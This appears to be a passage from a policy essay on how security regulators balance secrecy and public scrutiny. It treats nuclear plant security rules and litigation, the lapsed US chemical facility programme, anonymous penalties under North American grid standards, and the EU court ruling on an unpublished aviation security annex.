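The court rejected both arguments in 2009. On secrecy, it said the case differed from earlier ones in which agencies had relied on undisclosed general factual information. Here, Congress had specifically authorised the NRC to withhold Safeguards Information, and the law on administrative procedure exempts information that another statute protects. The NRC could therefore rely on its own files and expertise when writing a rule. All three judges agreed on this point.

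Two judges accepted that guards cannot shoot down an airliner, and that the NRC could leave the prevention of aircraft attacks to other federal agencies while requiring plants to limit the damage. The NRC had said that "detailed, site-specific engineering studies" confirmed that an aircraft was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radiation. Judge Sidney Thomas, dissenting, replied that the studies available in the record, some of which the NRC had commissioned, all found that some plants might not withstand the impact of a commercial jet.

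Secrecy hurts outsiders most in this disagreement. They could read the studies that favoured them and the NRC's conclusion, but they were in a poor position to check the engineering behind that conclusion. The court did not check it either. Judges may overturn an agency's decision only if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the majority asked whether the NRC's view was plausible. The ruling does not settle whether the NRC was right, though the agency may well have been, since its later studies looked at particular plants and at protective measures that the earlier ones could not have included.

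Courts have been less willing to accept secrecy as a reason to skip a public duty altogether. In an earlier case over a spent fuel storage facility, the NRC refused to consider terrorism in its environmental review, arguing among other things that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security issues. Mondaq's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that the Ninth Circuit agreed with Mothers for Peace's claim under environmental law but rejected the group's other claims. So an agency may have to assess a risk even if it cannot publish everything it finds.

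Mothers for Peace kept returning to the court. In February 2009, while the judges were still considering the aircraft case, *Initial Brief for Petitioner* (Curran, Spielberg and Fraser, 2009) opened the argument in another of the group's cases against the NRC, with the utility Pacific Gas & Electric on the NRC's side. Such groups have been able to get into court, but they have difficulty proving that a decision is wrong when they can't see the best evidence. A closed hearing, with vetted lawyers and experts for both sides, would help with that, and would be easier to arrange than one over classified material.

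### Britain and the international guidance

Britain divides the material in a similar way but prescribes less. In 2017 its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, published security assessment principles that describe the outcomes a site should achieve and let the operator choose how to achieve them. A separate restricted document describes the attackers' capabilities. The operator has to write a security plan, explain why its measures are sufficient, and get the regulator's approval.

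A British reader can see what inspectors look for but would learn less about a typical site's defences than an American reader, whose regulations still list many measures. The drawback is that the British approach, like other outcome-based standards, relies more on the inspector's judgment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that advises governments on nuclear security, asks each state in non-binding guidance to define the threat and to protect information whose disclosure could compromise the security of nuclear material or facilities. It also asks states to identify sensitive information, grade it by the harm that disclosure could do, and limit it to people who need it. Each government decides how much of its threat description to publish.

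### The 2026 proposal to remove numbers from the public rule

The United States is moving closer to the British approach. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its rules wholesale and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security. The NRC (2026) announced its proposal in June, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the existing security rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

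The proposal keeps the design basis threat and the duty to defeat it. It would remove or relax many of the specific requirements:

| Subject | Current public rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders | At least ten | Each plant decides how many it needs |
| Lighting for surveillance | 0.2 foot-candles | Any technology that detects and assesses intruders |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | At intervals based on risk |
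| On-the-job training for guards | 40 hours | Each plant decides |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full exercise | Once a year | Once every three years |

The changes in the last two rows would lower a number but keep it public. Each plant would still hold at least one full exercise of its own a year, and the NRC cannot repeal the statute that requires the mock attack it monitors every three years. The changes in the first four rows would remove the number from the binding public text. Many of the old specifics would remain as voluntary guidance, and each plant's confidential plan would describe what it actually does.

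This change would slightly improve security through secrecy. An attacker who knows the figure of ten knows the fewest armed responders he will face, and can guess that the NRC thinks a force of about that size can defeat the assumed attackers. But the public would lose one of the few numbers it can use to judge a plant. If a whistleblower reported today that a plant had only seven armed responders, any reader could see that it was below the standard minimum. Under the new rule, only someone who had read the plan could tell whether seven was too few.

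The NRC defends the change by arguing that modern sensors can outperform a guard watching a lit field, and that new reactors may have safety built into the design. Both points are reasonable. It also estimates that the change would save $561 million over 30 years at its higher discount rate, with $557 million of that going to the industry. It does not cite secrecy as a reason for the change.

Whether the looser wording weakens security therefore depends largely on how the NRC checks plants' defences. The NRC would review a new applicant's measures before approving its plan. If an existing plant used the new freedom to change its defences, the NRC would verify them through inspection, so a mistake could last until an inspector found it. The proposal would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two phrases mean the same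 in practice. An inspector could hardly have measured the difference between them, and the mock attack tests a plant's security much better than either phrase does.

A more radical provision would exempt some reactors from most of the physical security rule. To qualify, a company would have to show that the assumed attackers could not release too much radiation by sabotaging any combination of equipment within their reach, even if no guards or operators intervened. This is sensible for a very safe design, but the exemption would depend on one analysis, which would have to describe in detail how an attack might proceed and would probably stay restricted. A company could also rely entirely on the police or another outside force to respond to an attack, if the commissioners approved in advance.

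The proposal is public, so people have been able to comment on it. NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026) announced an online meeting for 13 July where people could question the staff, although the NRC was not collecting comments for its decision there. NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) then extended the original comment deadline of 27 July.

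Other changes point towards fewer rules and narrower review. In February the NRC dropped three planned rules, one of them first proposed in 2007, that were meant to improve the security of spent fuel and of a future underground store. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that the NRC cited the president's order among its reasons.

In November the NRC approved new procedures for hearings in which outsiders contest a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that NRC staff will no longer have to provide a file of documents for the hearing, and that the parties may leave out non-public drafts and certain internal communications. Judges will face strict deadlines. The NRC abandoned a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers, which would have hurt small local groups most. The rules apply to cases announced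 from 3 December 2026.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that Congress established in 1957, reviews the safety of reactors. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a notice, published by the NRC in November, which states that these reviews do not cover threat assessment, physical security or mock attacks. If more of a plant's defences move into its confidential plan, the committee would not review them, but Congress could compensate by asking GAO to repeat its 2006 audit, this time comparing the number of guards in each plan with the old minimum of ten.

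## Chemical plants: published objectives and confidential site plans

There are far more chemical plants than nuclear plants, and they vary more, so a single list of defences would suit few of them. From 2007 to July 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) regulated the riskiest chemical plants through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The department published broad objectives and approved each company's confidential plan for meeting them. The programme ended when Congress did not renew it.

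DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the programme in its later years. In 2023 the United States had about 45,000 facilities with hazardous chemicals, and CISA had designated about 3,200 of them as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 audit.

### From a public list to a confidential tier

Suppose a company makes swimming-pool chemicals and keeps a toxic gas in large tanks. The procedure in this example comes from eCFR's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards*.

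The first step was public. An appendix to the regulation lists "chemicals of interest" and the quantity of each at which a facility must report, and the counting rules are public too. For example, a mixture counts if the toxic chemical makes up at least 1 percent of its weight, but propane in tanks of 10,000 pounds or less does not. A company could avoid the programme by keeping its stock just below the threshold, but that would also leave less for a terrorist to release or steal.

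Once the pool company held enough of the gas, it had 60 days to file an online survey, called a Top-Screen, describing the amount, its concentration and how the company stored it. If it did not file, officials could presume the site was high-risk and order the company to comply.

DHS then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers, with the most dangerous sites in Tier 1. It notified the company in writing but kept the tier confidential so that terrorists could not look up the best targets. The regulation gives no formula for assigning tiers. A company that had materially changed its operations could ask DHS to reconsider whether its site was still high-risk, but the regulation does not list tier placement among the decisions a company could challenge at a hearing.

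### How "control access" became a commitment

The pool company next had to assess its own weaknesses and write a site security plan that addressed each of them. The plan also had to meet 18 published standards, most of which are a line or two long. The entire standard on sabotage, for instance, is "Deter insider sabotage". DHS could reject a plan only for failing to meet the standards, not for lacking a particular measure, such as a fence of a certain height.

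An inspector could hardly enforce such short standards on their own, so the plan had to supply the detail. The standard on access requires a facility to screen people and vehicles and to keep its identification system up to date. The pool company might have turned this and the standard on delaying attackers into the following promises, which are also invented:

| Published objective | Promise in the confidential plan | How an inspector could check |
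|---|---|---|
| Screen people who enter | Staff enter the tank yard by one gate, with a badge and a code | Watch the gate and try the other doors |
| Keep identification up to date | The company cancels a departing employee's badge within four hours | Compare staff departures with badge records |
| Screen vehicles | A guard matches every delivery to a booking made the day before | Compare the gate log with the bookings |
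| Delay an attack until help arrives | A cage around the valves resists hand tools for ten minutes, and guards arrive within eight | Check the cage's test certificate and time a drill |

Publishing the promise about badges would do little harm. An attacker could learn from the last promise how much faster he has to work, and that kind of detail justifies keeping a plan confidential.

DHS reviewed a plan on paper, then sent inspectors to the site before giving final approval. The company then had to carry out the plan. If a departing employee's badge still worked the next morning, any two inspectors would have agreed that the company had broken its commitment, even though the published standard contains no deadline.

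California's AI law also holds a developer to the document it writes, but no official has to approve that document first. DHS, by contrast, could have sent back the pool company's plan if it promised only to cancel badges "promptly". The plans are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers insisted on more precise wording.

### The cost in time and consistency

Because every plan was different, an inspector had to study each one before visiting. CISA officials told GAO that they were to inspect high-risk sites every two years, which meant about 1,600 inspections a year. If each inspection took two people one week, including preparation and the report, the work would have required about 70 full-time inspectors. Companies reduced this work a little by auditing themselves every year and keeping dated records of drills, security incidents and equipment tests.

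Consistency was harder to achieve. One plant could promise to cancel badges within four hours, a similar plant in the same tier could promise three days, and DHS could approve both plans. The company that promised four hours would be easier to catch in a violation. The regulation put one official in charge of keeping the programme "uniform, impartial, and fair" and let companies submit plans based on an industry group's programme, which could reduce the variation. But only people with access to many plans could judge whether similar plants faced similar demands.

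The penalties made precise promises less risky than they are under the AI laws. DHS responded to a violation with an order that explained the deficiency and set a deadline for fixing it. Only a company that disobeyed the order faced closure or a fine, which the regulation puts at up to $41,093 a day. The pool company could therefore promise to cancel badges within four hours without risking a large fine the first time it took five hours.

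### Who could read the plans, and how companies could contest a finding

The plans belonged to a legal category called Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, which also covered Top-Screen information, companies' assessments of their own weaknesses, inspection documents, and related DHS letters. Like the nuclear industry's Safeguards Information, this material was controlled rather than classified.

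DHS's *Evaluating Need to Know for Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* sets out two conditions that readers had to meet. They had to need the information for their work, and they had to become an "Authorized User", which involved training and an application. Managers, technical advisers, lawyers and local officials could qualify. DHS could demand a background check, but unlike the nuclear rules, the regulation did not require one for everybody.

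Many people qualified. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) records 14,252 applications in 2022, up from 11,444 in 2020. The 2022 figure is more than four applications for every high-risk facility, and Kerckhoffs worried about this kind of wide circulation.

The protection also had a gap. It covered the reports companies sent to the government but not the source material behind them, as Coyle points out in the blog post *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*. The pool company would have had to lock away the copy of its alarm drawing that went into the plan, but it could have left the original in an engineer's open drawer.

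A company that disputed an order could ask for a hearing before a DHS lawyer who had not worked on the case. It had only seven days to give notice, but the order was normally suspended in the meantime, and DHS had to prove its facts first. The company's lawyer had to be qualified to hold the protected information. The hearing was a fairly good way to contest a finding, partly because the company had written the site plan and already knew most of the evidence.

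A company could not be sure of seeing the government's documents. According to the eCFR, DHS had "sole discretion" over whether to give a company protected information to defend itself at a hearing. If a case went to court, the government could ask to black out passages, replace them with a summary, or admit the facts they would prove. The judge read the original in private and had to approve the substitute if it still allowed the company to prepare its defence. The court kept the full text under seal for any appeal.

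People who lived near a plant had much weaker rights. Under the regulation, only the Secretary of Homeland Security may sue to enforce it, and the protected information was generally unavailable in other lawsuits. A neighbour who suspected that the pool company had stopped guarding its tanks could complain to CISA but could not read the plan or ask a court to enforce it.

### Guidance that went ten years without an update

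Broad standards may last for decades, but the guidance that explains them goes out of date. The programme's cyber standard requires companies to deter sabotage carried out through their computers, including the systems that control chemical processes. Inspectors reviewed companies' policies, interviewed staff and checked that sites had put the agreed measures in place, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020).

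GAO found that the guidance on meeting the programme's standards, including the cyber standards, had not changed in more than ten years, and that the programme had no process for routinely reviewing its cyber guidance. A company could therefore have carried out its plan fully while using defences designed for older attacks. Inspectors' cyber training also did not fully follow some recommended practices. GAO made six recommendations, including that DHS review the guidance and improve the training.

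This failure had little to do with secrecy. Dark Reading reports in *CISA to Congress* that officials were planning new rules to strengthen the physical and cyber standards when the programme lapsed.

### The lapse in July 2023

The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*. Senator Rand Paul then blocked the renewal just before the Senate's summer recess, as Axios' *Authorizations another challenge for Congress in September* (2023) reports. The chemical industry supported the programme and lobbied for its return.

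The legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The 18 standards remain in the online regulations but have no force, and CISA's *Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* confirms that the agency can no longer make facilities carry out their plans. The pool company could have stopped guarding its gate the next day without breaking this rule. Every plan depended on the same federal law, so thousands of site-specific commitments stopped being binding at once.

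Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. But the public could hardly have noticed a plant dropping a measure that had been kept secret from them, so their silence is poor evidence that security stayed the same. Three years later, CISA told GAO that it had not assessed the effects of the change. When the auditors asked for the programme's old data, CISA no longer had it in a form they could readily review.

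Companies and officials agreed that the worst loss was the ability to vet staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot do themselves. Four months after the lapse, CISA estimated that about 36,000 people had gone unvetted and that it "likely would have identified" a known or suspected terrorist among them. The second claim looks somewhat overconfident, because the agency had found "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties since vetting began in 2015, or roughly one every nine months if the number was close to 10.

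### The January 2024 break-in

Six months after the lapse, an intruder got into the online system through which companies had submitted their surveys and plans. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* dates the intrusion to 23–26 January 2024. The intruder installed a malicious program on an Ivanti remote-access device and used it several times over two days. CISA then took the system offline.

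The intruder may have had access to Top-Screens, vulnerability assessments, site security plans, user accounts and the personal details of people whom companies had submitted for vetting. The assessments could include the location of security features, and the plans could include the types of barriers, alarms and cyber controls. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied data or got beyond the Ivanti device. The files were encrypted, and the intruder did not have access to the keys.

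The plans therefore probably stayed secret, although the only publicly described investigation is CISA's own. Coyle also notes that this was the only known attack on the system in more than 15 years. The incident shows that one faulty device can put thousands of companies' plans at risk at once, and that encryption with well-separated keys matters more than the outer barrier. It does not prove that governments should never collect such plans. Governments could also reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive pages at the plant, as Illinois lets AI developers require their auditors to do.

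CISA (2024) did not write to the companies until 20 June, almost five months after the break-in. It asked them to tell the people it had vetted, because it had never been authorised to collect those people's addresses. While the programme was in force, officials could require a company to revise its assessment, and therefore its plan, for security reasons. By 2024 the programme had lapsed, and CISA could only encourage companies to maintain their defences and reset reused passwords.

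### What happened to the plans

CISA still holds the old site plans and protects them as before. In November 2024 it told the public that anyone reading them still had to be an Authorized User with a need to know. The programme's own confidentiality rules had lapsed with the rest of the programme, so CISA cited a separate statute that requires it to protect material it receives.

That statute covers CISA's copies. It is less clear what protects the copies held by companies, consultants and former employees, since the rule that bound them is inactive. A company can use ordinary confidentiality agreements, but the government may no longer be able to fine someone who passes on a plan. A law that creates confidential plans would do better to state that they must stay protected even if companies no longer have to follow them.

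New information is even less protected. CISA offers chemical companies free advice and site assessments through a voluntary programme called ChemLock. Coyle reports that the agency did not extend the old protection to ChemLock because it believed it had no legal authority to do so. A company that asks for help therefore has to describe its weaknesses without the confidentiality it had when the government could require disclosure.

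CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reports that Congress has not revived the programme. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to vet their staff voluntarily and seek new legal authority if necessary, but CISA did not agree. CISA's active chemical security staff had fallen from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025.

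Even if Congress restored the law now, CISA could not simply start enforcing the plans it has stored. The old rules required every high-risk facility to file a new Top-Screen within about three years of its last approved plan, so all of them would have been due to file again by the end of September 2026.

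## The electricity grid: published rules and unnamed violators

The chemical programme published short objectives and kept each company's detailed promises secret. Electricity regulators in North America publish much more of their rules. They keep secret which sites matter most and, with few exceptions, which companies have broken the rules.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, drafts the security standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them, they bind the companies that own or run the grid. FERC approved the first set of Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in January 2008. Anyone can read these standards, so a utility's engineers need no clearance or special training to learn what they must do.

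NERC can fine a company that breaks a standard, but it must file a notice of penalty with FERC. The company then has 30 days to ask for a review. If the company does not ask for one, and FERC does not start a review itself, the penalty takes effect on the 31st day.

### Who may see the details of a site

Sensitive details of particular sites are controlled as Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII). FERC began restricting such material after the attacks of September 2001. In its original rule, FERC (2003) explained that the Freedom of Information Act was an unsatisfactory way to give dangerous material to people with a specific need for it, because a document released to one person under the act is in effect available to everyone. FERC therefore appointed a coordinator who can give a document to, for example, an engineering consultant under a non-disclosure agreement and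 refuse it to others.

Congress exempted CEII from freedom-of-information requests in 2015. When FERC updated its rule the following year, it was receiving more than 7,000 documents a year that companies had marked as sensitive, and about 200 requests to see such information (FERC 2016).

The physical security standard, CIP-014, shows how the public rule and the restricted details work together. It requires transmission line owners to identify substations whose loss could destabilize the grid, split it apart or cause cascading failures. Owners must assess how someone might attack those substations, then write a plan to secure them.

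Suppose a utility has 40 substations, and its analysis shows that losing any one of three could cause a cascading blackout. An attacker can find all 40 on maps and satellite photographs, but would need a good model of the grid to identify those three. This is why the rule requiring utilities to identify such substations is public but the resulting list is not.

A utility could save money by leaving a substation off its list, and the public would never know. CIP-014 addresses this by requiring an unaffiliated third party to verify the list. It also requires an unaffiliated reviewer to examine the security plan. According to a NERC petition about the standard, utilities must have procedures to protect the information they show these reviewers. The first version of CIP-014 also required utilities to keep their evidence of compliance at their own facilities, much as Illinois will let AI developers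 require auditors to read documents on the premises. NERC later asked FERC to remove that provision from CIP-014.

In March 2014, FERC ordered NERC to write CIP-014 within 90 days. To meet the deadline, NERC shortened its periods for comments and industry votes, as FERC (2014) noted in the final rule that November. The NRC had dealt with urgent threats to nuclear plants through orders that it withheld from the public, but CIP-014 suggests that a regulator can publish a rule even when it has to act quickly.

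NERC has since been working on a replacement. A June 2025 draft, NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), would require owners to check at least every 36 months which substations meet criteria listed in an attachment. Inspectors can check compliance with a published timetable like this, and attackers learn almost nothing from it.

### What auditors found in the published standards

Because the standards are public, outsiders can look for omissions. GAO's *Preparing for Evolving Cybersecurity Threats Facing the U.S. Electric Grid* (2019) reports that FERC had not ensured that its approved standards fully addressed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which is leading federal guidance. GAO judged that the standards fully covered the control of who can log in to a system, only partly covered staff training and data security, and did not address a company's overall strategy for managing risk. The framework is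 also public, so a researcher with no special access could repeat this comparison.

GAO also criticised the threshold that determines which power plants must meet the full set of cybersecurity standards. FERC had based it on an analysis that left out the risk of a coordinated attack on plants in different places. If the threshold is 1,500 megawatts, for example, attackers could remove 5,600 megawatts by disabling four 1,400-megawatt plants, none of which would have to meet the full standards.

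An attacker can use a public threshold to find the less protected plants. But keeping the threshold secret would not have protected those plants from an attacker who could guess that small plants have weaker defences, and it would have made the flaw harder for outsiders to notice. GAO recommended that FERC evaluate the risk of a coordinated attack and consider changing the standards to cover more of the federal guidance. FERC agreed with both recommendations.

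### Penalties without names

NERC filed its first penalties under the CIP standards in July 2010 and called the companies "unidentified registered entities". FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) lists only one case up to then in which NERC named the violator. NERC named the Southwestern Power Administration, a federal electricity seller, because the agency had disputed FERC's authority to fine a federal body.

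The notices withheld the utility's name but usually described the violation and the repair, and sometimes the equipment. A reader could learn how a utility had been vulnerable but not which one. Withholding the name worked only as long as nobody could match the description to the company. An employee could leak the name, or an outsider could deduce it from a minor detail.

In 2018 FERC received its first freedom-of-information request for a violator's name. Many more followed, and each time FERC's staff had to decide whether the name would help an attacker when combined with the published details. They released a few names. As an example of a harmless case, they cited a company that had broken a since-retired rule about keeping adequate logs.

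A much larger case came on 25 January 2019, when NERC filed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations. The 765-page notice listed a "lack of management engagement, support, and accountability" among the causes and said that the violations together had posed a serious risk to the grid. None had caused a power cut. A week later, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) cited several industry sources in naming the company as Duke Energy. CIO Dive reports that the Wall Street Journal also confirmed the name, and that Duke had reported most of the violations itself.

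The regulators and the reporters agreed that timing mattered but disagreed about when it was safe to name Duke. The regulators had withheld the name because Duke might discover more weaknesses while it overhauled its security. The reporters published it because their sources said Duke had improved its defences in recent years.

Fifteen groups and individuals, including utility associations, asked to take part in FERC's handling of the penalty. FERC (2019) refused them all and did not review the penalty. Under its policy, outsiders can intervene only if the penalised company asks for a review or FERC begins one. A company that has settled has little reason to ask for a review, so outsiders are least likely to be heard when the regulator and the company agree.

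### The proposal to publish names and its reversal

In August 2019 FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019) invited comments on a different split between public and restricted information. NERC would publish a cover letter with the company's name, the standard it had broken and the amount of the penalty. It would describe the violation and the repair in a restricted attachment. NERC would file the notice only after the company had fixed the problem, and could still ask FERC to withhold a name in exceptional cases.

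The letter would identify the standard but not the requirement within it. For example, one CIP standard covers background checks, training and security awareness for staff with access to critical equipment. A reader would learn that the company had a problem in that area, but not whether it had skipped a background check or a training course.

The Energy Department broadly supported the plan to name violators, and described protecting the grid while reporting violations openly as "worthy but challenging" (Department of Energy, 2019). Public Citizen (2019) applauded the plan but wanted the regulators to do more about cybersecurity.

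Trade groups for the utilities opposed publication, and in 2020 they won. Utility Dive reports that staff at FERC and NERC decided to treat the whole of each penalty filing as restricted information, and that NERC would stop posting even redacted versions. The public therefore ended up with less information than it had before the regulators proposed to be more open:

| Part of the notice | 2010 to 2018 | 2019 proposal | 2020 decision |
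|---|---|---|---|
| Company's name | Withheld, with one exception | Published | Withheld |
| Standard broken | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Size of penalty | Published | Published | Withheld |
| Violation and repair | Largely published | Withheld | Withheld |

### What a name tells attackers and customers

The case for secrecy is that attackers who can link a company's name to a weakness know where to concentrate. FERC made this argument in 2006, when it first wrote its rules on penalties. Even without technical details, a large fine for poor management suggests that a company has other, undiscovered weaknesses. The staff who proposed publishing names in 2019 accepted that hackers might respond by scanning a named company's systems or sending its employees fraudulent emails. They thought the cover letter would still reveal too little for a well-informed attack.

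Michael Mabee, a campaigner who spent two decades handling freedom-of-information requests for the federal government, sued FERC for the violators' names in November 2019. Mabee (2025) replies in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* that attackers already have a better guide, because NERC publishes a list of all 1,744 registered companies and what each one does. This answers only part of the objection, because NERC's list shows which companies matter to the grid but doesn't suggest which may be easier to attack, as a list of violators does.

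His stronger argument is that the public cannot judge a regulator whose decisions it cannot see. NERC is funded by the industry it regulates, and customers may end up paying the fines. According to Mabee, utilities have in several cases asked to recover penalties through electricity bills without their customers knowing. A fine may also be small for a large utility. Duke served more than 7 million electricity customers, so its $10 million fine came to less than $1.50 per customer.

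Publicity could deter a company even when a fine does not. Commissioner Richard Glick agreed with FERC's decision to exclude outsiders from the Duke case, but he wrote that regulators should name companies responsible for serious or numerous violations. He expected managers to take more care if their companies might be named.

The Duke case also shows what outsiders can learn when violators are named. After FERC released the name of the company in one of the 2010 notices, the campaign site Secure the Grid reported that it was Duke, that Duke had paid $5,000 at the time, and that the 2019 penalty covered the same kinds of violation. This does not prove that Duke had ignored the earlier problem, because two violations of the same standard can have different causes. But a customer or state legislator could reasonably ask the company about it, and could not have done so without knowing that Duke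 was the company in both cases.

Congress could get some of this scrutiny without publication. GAO examined restricted details of the threat to nuclear plants and published its conclusions, and it could do the same with NERC's penalty files. Customers would still not know whether their own utility had violated the rules.

### Does waiting for the repair solve the problem?

Delaying disclosure addresses much of the security concern when a violation is isolated and easy to fix. If a utility forgot to cancel a former employee's badge, an attacker gains nothing from learning about it once the utility has cancelled the badge and corrected its procedure. The delay also need not be long. According to the 2019 white paper, companies had usually finished their repairs before NERC filed a notice, so the new condition would not create a backlog.

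FERC's handling of old cases has been much less predictable. NERC filed two notices on the same day in July 2010, both for violations of the standard on staff access and training, and reported that both companies had already fixed the problem. FERC gave Mabee the name in one case in September 2019 and refused it in the other in January 2021. By January 2025 it had released 141 of the names he wanted and refused 1,349. All the violations had been fixed more than five years earlier, and most more than ten.

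In a refusal letter, FERC (2020) relied on the 2015 law protecting CEII and on an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. Mabee argues that FERC cannot claim the law requires secrecy while releasing some names and withholding others. FERC can answer that cases differ, because some of the published notices contain more revealing details than others. In court, FERC (2024) maintained that it had handed over everything that was not exempt. The case was still pending in January 2025, more than five years after Mabee sued.

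There is little evidence on whether releasing old names causes harm. The 2019 white paper, which FERC's staff helped write after releasing some names, predicted more scanning and fraudulent emails but did not cite an attack on any company that had been named. Mabee complains that FERC has offered only "vague assertion and conjecture". He also points out that the NRC names the nuclear plants it penalises. None of this proves that releasing names is harmless, since a named company might receive more fraudulent emails and never report it publicly.

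Delaying the release of a company's name works less well when its management is the problem. A utility with 127 violations can fix each one and still have the habits that produced them. The delay could last until an outside reviewer confirms that the wider overhaul is complete. It would also need a final deadline, so that the name doesn't stay secret forever if the overhaul is never finished.

The deadline would also have to take effect automatically. A CEII designation expires after at most five years unless FERC renews it, but FERC keeps the document restricted after that until its coordinator decides otherwise. If nobody asks, the document can stay secret indefinitely. A better rule would require the regulator to release the name on a fixed date unless it gave a written reason for keeping it secret.

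Regulators also need to decide at the start whether to publish the name or the technical details. From 2010 to 2018 they published the details, so releasing a name years later lets readers see how that company's defences failed. The 2019 proposal avoided this for new cases by publishing the name and keeping the details restricted. Combined with the delay, it seems a better compromise than the policy that replaced it, especially when an independent party has checked the company's repairs.

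### The 2026 request for tighter protection

In June 2026 a group of regional grid operators and utilities asked FERC to strengthen its protection of sensitive information. Indicated ISO/RTOs and Transmission Owners' *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) points out that FERC had not updated its CEII rule since 2016. The group did not ask FERC to reconsider the secrecy of penalties.

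Its main complaint concerns information that companies share with one another. The federal protection covers documents that a company submits to a government agency or that the agency produces. If one grid operator sends the same data to another, contracts and local rules have to protect it instead. A careless operator can therefore expose a careful neighbour's information, because a computer model of one region's power flows often includes details of the next region's equipment.

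More people are also asking for this information. New York's grid operator alone has recently handled between 1,421 and 2,461 requests a year, mostly from developers who want to connect new projects. The petitioners expect more requests as companies build data centres. They also worry that AI could combine many disclosures that each look harmless into something useful to an attacker.

FERC's standard non-disclosure agreement already includes some security duties based on NIST SP 800-171, the list that defence contractors often failed to follow. But FERC does not require an officer of the receiving company to confirm that the company has put those measures in place. The petitioners want recipients to verify or attest that they have done so. An attestation would make it easier to penalise a company that lied, but it would not replace an inspection.

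The petitioners acknowledge that excessive secrecy also causes problems. Developers need grid data to plan new connections, and researchers need it to study how to make the system more reliable. Some companies also have a reason to avoid the official category, because they can mark a document "confidential" and get similar protection, with less severe penalties if someone discloses it.

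## Aviation and pipelines: when the rules themselves are withheld

Anyone can read the standards that North American electricity companies must meet, but air passengers have sometimes had to obey rules they were not allowed to read. On 25 September 2005, staff at the security checkpoint at Vienna's airport refused to let Gottfried Heinrich through because they considered the tennis rackets in his cabin baggage prohibited articles. He boarded his flight anyway, and security staff ordered him off.

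The Austrian authorities said that rackets were on a list in the annex to an EU regulation. The European Commission had deliberately never published that annex. Heinrich asked an Austrian tribunal to declare his treatment illegal. The tribunal doubted that people could be expected to comply with a text they couldn't look up, and referred the question to the EU's highest court.

### Why the secret annex could not bind a passenger

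The EU's general law on aviation security, adopted in 2002, was public. It came with an indicative list of prohibited articles, including "Bludgeons: Blackjacks, billy clubs, baseball clubs or similar instruments". A passenger and a security guard could reasonably disagree about whether a tennis racket is similar to a billy club.

The same law kept three kinds of measure secret: performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment, detailed procedures containing sensitive information, and detailed criteria for exemptions. National authorities could pass these on to interested parties who needed to know them. In 2003 the Commission put its implementing measures into one annex and made the whole annex secret. When it amended the annex in 2004, it wrote in the public preamble that passengers needed an accessible list of what they could not carry, but still did not publish the annex.

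In *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009), the European Court of Justice ruled that the unpublished annex could not impose obligations on individuals. The EU treaty required regulations to appear in the Official Journal, the EU's public register of laws, before they took effect. The court also reasoned more generally that people must be able to find out exactly what their duties are and act accordingly. A member state could not avoid the problem by putting the secret rule into its own law, because both the national measure and the EU regulation behind it would have to be public.

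The Commission's case for secrecy was weak even under its own law, because it conceded at the hearing that a list of prohibited articles did not fall into any of the three secret categories. It had apparently classified the whole annex without asking which lines would help an attacker.

The judges did not establish whether the annex mentioned rackets or changed the public list. They said only that it might have changed the list, and that any such change could not be enforced against passengers. According to a press release, *Advocaat-Generaal Sharpston* (2008), the court's adviser, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, had suggested declaring the implementing regulation "non-existent" because the failure to publish was persistent and deliberate. The court did not go as far. It did not declare the regulation invalid, and it left the member states' own duties under the 2002 law intact. Airports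 could still stop passengers carrying baseball bats, because the published guidelines covered bats.

Austria, Poland and the United Kingdom had asked that, if the court struck down the regulation, the annex stay in force until the Commission could replace it. The court refused to let the annex keep any effect against individuals, even temporarily.

### How the EU divided its aviation rules

The Commission had already begun to fix the problem in August 2008, seven months before the judgment, when it replaced the old regulation with one that had a public annex. Agence Europe's *Commission publishes list of objects and substances prohibited on board aircraft* (2008) reports that the earlier secrecy had drawn "bitter criticism", especially from the European Parliament.

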